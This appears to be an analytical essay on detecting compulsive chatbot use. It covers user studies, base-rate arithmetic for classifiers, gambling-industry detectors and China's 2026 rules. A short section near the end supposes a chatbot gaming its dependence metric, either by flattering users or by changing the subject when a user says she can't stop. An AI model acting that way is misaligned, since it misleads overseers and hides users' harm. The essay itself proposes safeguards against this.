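Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

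Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People who stopped for two weeks also saw more people in person and felt more supported, while the time they spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. But stopping had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader wellbeing.

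These effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. In the main experiment, 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this difference.

Zhao and colleagues think that AI use displaced contact with other people. Without ChatGPT, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Someone can freely choose to ask a chatbot for a recipe, be pleased with the answer, and never notice that she has missed a chat with her mother. Self-service checkouts might make shoppers lonelier in the same way, even though people don't crave them. The findings therefore don't show that participants had been using ChatGPT compulsively.

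Loneliness is evidence of harm, but it doesn't show whether people could stop using AI. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the experiment, 81% stayed off AI completely. Doing so earned them an $80 bonus, and a person with a real problem might also manage two weeks for that amount. Scores for problematic use did not differ significantly between the groups at the follow-up.

The study recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded some of the people most likely to have a problem.

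Heavy daily users did not benefit more than light ones, but people who had held an account longer did. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Such a routine could reflect habit, reliance on a good tool, or compulsion.

The break also did not clearly change how much people used ChatGPT afterwards. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Social media users who were paid in the 2020 experiment kept their use down for weeks, but the ChatGPT data are too noisy to show that chatbots differ from social media in this way.

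A chatbot can do some harm to people who use it sensibly. Ruth's provider might want to encourage these users to ask a colleague now and then, but it would be wrong to treat them as addicts.

### What a provider can test without asking

Some checks need only existing records. The provider can recount Ruth's sessions using a longer period of inactivity to separate them, see whether the number of sessions rose on the day of a product release, and compare her working days with her holidays. It can also separate visits that followed a notification from those that didn't. If it already offers usage limits, it can check whether she set one and how often she overrode it. If it has withheld notifications at random, it can reanalyse the results for users whose visits were rising while their ratings fell.

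Withholding notifications, releasing a feature to half of users and making limits visible each require a new experiment. Companies routinely run experiments like these, usually without asking each user, and sending someone fewer alerts carries little risk. Adding a question about enjoyment or expected use is also easy, as long as users can ignore it.

The provider should ask for consent before it deliberately makes the service worse, pays people to stop using it, blocks their access, or asks about bereavements and breakups. Allcott and colleagues used a consent form and had approval from ethics boards at Stanford and New York University. Zhao and colleagues also obtained consent and approval from Stanford's board. Paying people to stop needs particular care when they are going through a hard period, because they could lose something that is helping them.

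## Whether an AI system could detect the pattern in a user

Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot one night in April that she meant to stop using it a month ago. The chatbot can respond to that sentence, but it has no record of her sessions rising from 10 a week to 25. The provider's visit log records every session but not her intention to stop. A model-side detector, a classifier that flags a user's pattern of use as possibly compulsive, could use the conversation, the log or both.

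### Who can see what

A chatbot's model works from the text it receives, which is the current conversation and, on some services, notes saved from earlier ones. The provider can see much more, though for some of it the provider has to analyse private conversations:

| Signal | Model in one conversation | Model with memory | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says she regrets using the chatbot | Yes | Yes | If it analyses conversations |
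| User mentions lost sleep, missed work or neglected friends | Yes | Yes | If it analyses conversations |
| User promises to stop, then returns and promises again | No | Perhaps | If it analyses conversations |
| Visit times and session counts | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Ratings | No | No | Yes |
| Overridden limits, deleted and reopened accounts | No | No | Yes |
| Use of other chatbots | If she mentions it | If she mentions it | If it analyses conversations |

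Gambling companies also can't see what their customers do on other services, which is the limitation in the last row. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, note that many people who ban themselves from gambling sites get round the ban, typically through online services it doesn't cover. Similarly, if Ruth moved half of her sessions to a rival chatbot, her provider would think she had cut down.

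Conversations can reveal harm that a log can't. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, described using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. The study defines dependence by what became secondary to the chatbot, not just by how often someone used it. Sharma and colleagues similarly instructed the model that graded users' reliance on Claude to treat direct statements of dependence as strong evidence, to lower the grade for people who still had other resources and relationships, and not to confuse extensive use with dependence.

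Frequency of use looks like a more promising log signal than session length. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults about AI dependence and four aspects of the time they spent with chatbots. Frequency of use and change in use over time differed significantly between groups, but the length of a single session didn't. These were participants' own estimates, which can differ greatly from logged use.

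The provider could also combine the two kinds of evidence by adding a line to the model's instructions that gives, for example, the user's number of sessions this week and in January. OpenAI already carries some information between conversations for other risks. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

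### What the detector would learn from

A classifier for compulsive use has to be trained on users already labeled "compulsive" or "not compulsive". No laboratory test can supply those labels, so they would probably come from a questionnaire. The provider would survey a random sample of users, match their answers to their logs, and train the classifier to predict the answers from the logs. The classifier could then score users who didn't take the survey. OpenAI has already matched automated analysis of ChatGPT conversations to users' survey answers, so a provider could collect the necessary data.

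*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) shows what the questions might look like. Its participants reported whether they often opened a chatbot without intending to, spent progressively more time with chatbots, put off necessary tasks because of them, and lost sleep over them. The first item is useful because logs don't record intentions. The second is a poor choice for training because a classifier that sees session times could predict the answer from those times alone. The scale omits failed attempts to cut down because a separate dependence scale in the same survey already covered them. A provider that copied only these four items would therefore miss some of the best evidence of compulsion.

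Whatever questions the survey asks, a classifier trained on the answers learns to recognise people who *say* they have a problem. Suppose 5 users in every 100 are compulsive. The survey identifies 3 of them, misses 2 who don't think anything is wrong, and wrongly includes 2 others who are in control but feel guilty. A classifier that reproduced the survey results perfectly would score 100% in the provider's tests, but it would miss two-fifths of the compulsive users, and two-fifths of its flags would be wrong. More data wouldn't help, because the errors are in the answers the classifier is learning to copy.

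In the Facebook study, Cheng and colleagues found that problematic users differed from others more in how many posts and comments about social media or phone addiction they had seen than in how many sessions they had. A classifier trained on the users' answers could learn to treat seeing such posts as a warning sign. If reading about addiction makes people feel guilty, the classifier would flag people for what they had read.

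*Always Want to Use it for Everything* reports a mismatch between existing scales of AI dependence and participants' own accounts of whether they were dependent, so a detector trained on scale scores would flag different people from one trained on those accounts. Interviews by clinicians would give better labels, but interviewing even a few hundred users would cost far more than a survey.

### How often a flag would be right

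Cheng and colleagues reported the differences between problematic users and others as effect sizes. An effect size, $d$, is the distance between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it converts into a measure of how well a detector could separate them:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic user scores higher than a randomly chosen other user. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

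| Measure | $d$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Posts seen about social media or phone addiction | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Distinct hours of the day with a visit | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| How valuable users found their time on Facebook | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Time spent | 0.28 | 0.58 |

These figures are approximations because real usage data aren't normally distributed, but they are all close to chance. Problematic users also gave higher ratings of value, the opposite of what divergence would predict, so a detector that treated a low rating as a warning sign would have an AUC of 0.43, which is worse than chance.

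Combining measures improves detection only modestly. Suppose the provider uses eight signals from the study: sessions, time, distinct hours, late-night visits, messages sent, the share of notifications answered, the share of time on the News Feed, and deactivation. If these were independent, their combined effect size would be the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes, or about 0.56, which gives an AUC of 0.65. Several of them measure much the same thing, so a real combination would probably do worse.

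With an AUC of 0.58, time on the site is a poor way to judge whether any one user is problematic. If the provider flagged everyone who spent more time there than 90% of unproblematic users, it would catch about 16% of the problematic ones. At the study's estimated prevalence of 3.1%, roughly one flag in 20 would be correct.

Now suppose someone builds a far better detector, with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of problematic users) and a specificity of 90% (it leaves 90% of other users alone). On the bell-curve assumption its effect size would be about 2.1, more than seven times that of time spent. For every 10,000 users, it would give these results:

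| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic users | 248 | 62 | 310 |
| Other users | 969 | 8,721 | 9,690 |

Of the 1,217 people flagged, 248, or about one in five, have a problem. The detector rarely flags someone without a problem, but there are 31 such people for every person with one. Specificity would have to rise to 97.4% for half of the flags to be right.

Running the detector repeatedly produces more false alarms. If it checked everyone once a month and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag 72% of unproblematic users at least once in a year. In practice, it would tend to flag the same unusual people each time, so fewer people would be flagged, but some of them would be flagged many times.

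All of these effect sizes compare different people over the same four weeks. A detector that compared each user with their own past might do better, and incentive-sensitization theory gives a reason to expect that. Cheng and colleagues' data can't show how much better it would do, and a trend estimated from 20 ratings is very noisy.

### What gambling companies have learned

Online gambling companies have tried to detect problem users for years, partly because some countries require licence holders to identify problem gambling. These include the UK, Spain, Germany, Sweden and Denmark, according to *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022). The companies have excellent records, since every bet, deposit and withdrawal is linked to an account.

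Five large operators agreed on nine "markers of harm", including more frequent gambling, more frequent deposits, failed deposits and late-night play. A player scores from 0 to 3 on each, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 leads to some kind of intervention. One of the rules looks for a deposit 2.5 times the player's own average over the past six months. Ruth's sessions have risen by the same factor. In data from one sports betting site, fewer than 1% of players scored high enough for an intervention on an average day.

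A points system like this reflects its designers' judgement, while a classifier has to be trained on labelled examples. Auer and Griffiths used the records of 1,287 online casino players who had answered the nine questions of the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire. They trained classifiers to predict the answers from each player's previous 30 days of records. Problem gamblers lost more money per day and per session, deposited more often within a session, and more often ran their accounts down to almost nothing.

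Auer and Griffiths describe the accuracy of their predictions as high. But an earlier study they cite, by Louderback and colleagues, reported AUCs between 0.58 and 0.657, little better than the Facebook figures. The most informative signals in the casino data concern money, especially attempts to win back losses. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, because someone with a monthly subscription pays the same for 10 sessions a week as for 25.

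The casino players had also chosen to take the test, which the operator kept in the "Responsible Gaming" section of its website. People who look there are probably more worried than the average player, and a detector's flags are right more often in such a group. In another study, 18% of online poker players who completed the same questionnaire counted as problem gamblers. At that prevalence, 64% of the flags from the detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right. If a company used the same detector on a population with a prevalence of 3.1%, only 20% of its flags would be right.

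Other gambling researchers have avoided questionnaires by using self-exclusion, in which players block themselves from a site for a chosen period. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, used records from three platforms in six countries to study which behaviour led to it. Like deactivating a Facebook account, self-exclusion requires the player to give something up. But Auer and Griffiths argue against using it as a proxy for problem gambling, because many problem gamblers never exclude themselves and many who do have no problem. In one study they cite, just over half of the players who chose a six-month closure did so within a week of opening the account, including a fifth within a day. Hardly any of them could have developed a gambling problem on that site. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* adds that some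 problem gamblers aren't yet ready to change. A detector trained on self-exclusion would therefore miss people in trouble who hadn't tried to stop.

A chatbot provider that used deleted accounts as its label would face the same difficulty. Some people delete an account after a day because they don't like the product, and someone who can't stop using it may never try to quit.

### Detectors that read conversations

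OpenAI measures something close to problematic use from what people write. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide for telling healthy engagement from "emotional reliance", such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company estimates that 0.03% of messages and about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

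That is 15 users in every 10,000, so false alarms are a much bigger problem than at 3.1%. A detector with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 1,010 people, and 12 of them would be real cases. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for its own detector, but it compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

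The estimate also doesn't measure urges or whether users return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it as evidence that some users have, or risk developing, pathological emotional dependence, which it describes as involving intense need and craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Users can have heightened attachment without any of these, and compulsive use doesn't require attachment.

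OpenAI put more effort into changing the model's replies than into identifying particular users. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use. The score also measures only the model's replies, and people could keep depending on a model that always replied well. Clinicians who rated responses on mental health, reliance and suicide agreed with each other about what counted as a good reply only 71–77% of the time.

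Nguyen, Li and colleagues ran the most relevant test of a detector on chatbot users, published in November 2026 as *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They analysed conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. Drawing on earlier research, they listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, and human annotators marked every instance in 114 transcripts. The researchers then asked three open models to find the same behaviours, judging one message at a time with up to five messages of context on either side.

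For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 score of 0.70 or more. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found). The models did well at recognising claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs, and cases where users let the AI judge their feelings for them.

One of the two failures was "compulsive return", the behaviour closest to Ruth's. It appeared once in 12,726 user messages, and no set-up detected it. Human annotators agreed less about it than about any other behaviour for which the researchers could measure agreement. Its rarity suggests that people seldom mention it in a chat, but a single example can't show that the models are bad at detecting it.

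The researchers couldn't easily use visit times to look for compulsive return either. Only 63 participants had usable timestamps, and half of those participants donated histories that covered about two and a half hours or less.

The good scores would also fall in ordinary use. To compare behaviours fairly, Nguyen and colleagues tested each detector on one positive example for every four negative ones, and they warn that the results don't show how precise the detectors would be at the rates at which the behaviours naturally occur. Emotional dependence on the AI, for example, appeared in only 1.4% of user messages, and the best detector for it had an F1 of 0.78. If precision and recall were both 0.78 in the test, and the false alarm rate stayed the same, about one flag in six would be correct in the full set of conversations. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers deliberately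 made half of the negative examples hard.

Some of the 14 behaviours are harmless in themselves. The most widespread was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and one user's request for stories about a chatbot's life as a spy counted as an example. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts, while the annotators found harm linked to the chatbot in 12. Even if all 12 were among the 72, only one in six transcripts flagged for these behaviours would involve such harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to behaviours that recur and build up over time, rather than to isolated ones.

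Labels could also come from what people write elsewhere. *Frictionless Love* (2026) used a language model to look for six signs of addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, in Reddit posts about AI companions. People describe failed attempts to quit much more openly on Reddit than to the chatbot, but a provider usually can't connect a Reddit post to an account, and shouldn't try to.

### What a weak signal can justify

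A flag that is right one time in five may still be useful if the response to it does little harm to people flagged by mistake. With the better detector, a response reaches 969 unproblematic users for every 248 problematic ones, so it does more good than harm overall if the average benefit to a problematic user is more than about four times the average harm to anyone else. A question that takes five seconds to dismiss could easily meet that condition, but locking people out of an app they need for work could not.

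*Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* describes a law that requires gambling operators to exclude players whom staff or other people identify as being at risk. The bans last at least a year, and players must apply in writing to return. Gamblers can lose their homes, which may justify banning some people by mistake. Such mistakes are much harder to justify for chatbot users when the evidence is session counts.

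The provider might instead tell Ruth that she has visited more often lately and ask whether that suits her. She could answer yes, choose a weekly limit, or turn such questions off. Her answer would also help the provider judge whether the flag was right. Suppose that 60% of flagged problematic users and 15% of the other people flagged say they would like to cut down. That leaves 149 problematic users and 145 others, so about half of the people who get any further help would have a problem. The drawback is that the other 99 problematic users say they are fine, and the provider should probably take them at their word.

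Trials give only indirect support for such prompts. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, letting people set their own limits reduced social media use by 16%, but everyone in that group received the feature, whether or not their use looked compulsive. OpenAI has added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions but included no results for them in its announcement. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* presents an algorithm that decides when to suggest a break to each user, but the researchers tested it only on simulated behaviour built from real ratings.

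Even a gentle prompt can hurt. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a chatbot encouraged one user to see a therapist. This reminded her that she couldn't afford one, and she wrote that she was beginning to hate herself. Another user felt sad to be confiding in an AI because it seemed to prove that she had nobody else. A prompt that implies users should be talking to people will be most painful for those who have no one to talk to.

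A flag can also make people think worse of themselves. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that some users already judge themselves morally for depending on AI. Flagging 969 people for compulsive use when they are in control could teach them to feel guilty about it. This kind of learned guilt makes reports of regret hard to interpret, and the next survey would then count some of these people as problematic users. The provider can reduce this risk by stating the behavior it observed ("25 visits this week") without labeling it.

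Privacy is a stronger objection to reading conversations than to counting visits. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own machines to avoid sending the donated chats to an outside company. A provider already holds the chats, but a record that Ruth may be a compulsive user is new sensitive information. If her employer pays for the account, she'd want to know whether the employer can see that record. The provider could show it only to Ruth, delete it after a few weeks, and let her switch the detector off.

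Paternalism is a weaker objection to asking users a question than to restricting their use. But Ruth may have decided that 25 sessions a week is right for her, and a provider that keeps asking is refusing to accept her answer. If she says "no" once, the provider should wait a good while before asking again.

### A provider that profits from return

A provider that earns more when people return has a reason to build a weak detector or use a good one badly. Shen and colleagues found posts about messages that users see when they try to delete their accounts. One message appealed to "the love that we shared", and a poster believed the company meant it to make people reconsider at the last moment. If the message works, the log will record an abandoned deletion that looks like a failed attempt to quit, though the product partly caused it.

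Break prompts can serve the same interest. The algorithm in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* schedules breaks to maximise long-run visits, on the theory that rest lets a user's interest recover. Many users may benefit from that. But its objective does not reward breaks that permanently reduce someone's use of the service, which a compulsive user may need.

If the provider trains the chatbot to reduce the number of flags, the model could learn to help people use it less, but it could also learn to flatter them. Flattery could raise satisfaction without reducing use, which would hide the problem if the detector relies on the gap between return and satisfaction. Ruth's gap of 3 came from a return trend 2 standard deviations above average and a rating trend 1 below. If a more flattering model lifted her rating trend to 2 above average, her gap would be zero and she would still be opening the app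 25 times a week. The HH version of ChatGPT, which people both preferred and returned to more often, shows that satisfaction and use can be high together without anyone aiming for it.

A detector that reads conversations would create a different risk. A model could lower the detector's count by changing the subject whenever Ruth began to say that she couldn't stop. The provider would see an improvement, although Ruth would have lost a chance to talk about the problem.

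Scores for good replies have a milder version of this weakness. In OpenAI's example of a desirable response, a user says they prefer talking to AI over people. The model replies that it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace it, and ends by asking why talking to it feels easier. A counsellor might ask the same question, but here it also invites the user to send the chatbot another message.

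The obvious precaution is to keep the flag out of the model's training and to judge any change by a measure that the model can't easily influence. For example, an outside researcher could check whether users visit only as often as they had planned to. If someone planned 10 sessions and had 25, flattery might have made the visits more enjoyable, but the researcher would still see that the user had exceeded the plan.

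### What China's rules require

China has gone furthest in regulating dependence by law. Draft rules appeared at the end of 2025, and Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe them as a marked expansion of the country's AI regulation beyond its early focus on online content. The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. It applies to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question-answering, work assistants and education fall outside it unless they involve that kind of interaction, so the rules don't protect Ruth if she uses an ordinary work assistant.

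Four requirements in the final text bear on dependence:

- Providers must not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships, and must not make dependence a goal of the service.
- They must be able to warn of the risk of excessive dependence.
- When they find that a user is showing signs of excessive dependence or addiction, they must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from AI.
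- They must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must let users leave without trying to keep them talking.

The December 2025 draft required providers to be able to recognise users' states, assess their emotions and degree of dependence while protecting their privacy, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The final text dropped the duty to assess each user's dependence. It still requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly, and a company probably could not warn of excessive dependence without looking for it. But providers must show the pop-up only when they find signs of dependence, so a company that looks less carefully will have to show fewer pop-ups.

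The two-hour reminder is easier to enforce. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the steps for users who show signs of dependence, but the text of the measures applies it to all continuous use. Ruth would not have seen it on the day in April, when her longest visit lasted 15 minutes. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* similarly criticises laws that focus on long sessions, since session length was the measure that didn't distinguish its groups. The European Commission, by contrast, criticised TikTok for disregarding how often people open the app.

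The pop-up may also be the wrong message. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which two researchers argue that such reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. They have not tested this in a trial, but the case for the pop-up is no stronger. Ruth already knows she is talking to a machine, and a reminder doesn't show her how often she visits or give her a way to cut down.

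Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or refusing to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan where a violation harms someone's life or health. These sums are trivial for a large company, though the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service. Providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit safety assessments. The required contents include how long people use the service, but not how often they return or how many users the provider has found to be dependent.

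The measures don't define excessive dependence or specify how accurately a provider must detect it. After the measures took effect, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quoted Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, on the need to develop supporting standards. Until those standards exist, one provider could count everyone who chats daily as dependent while another counts almost nobody.
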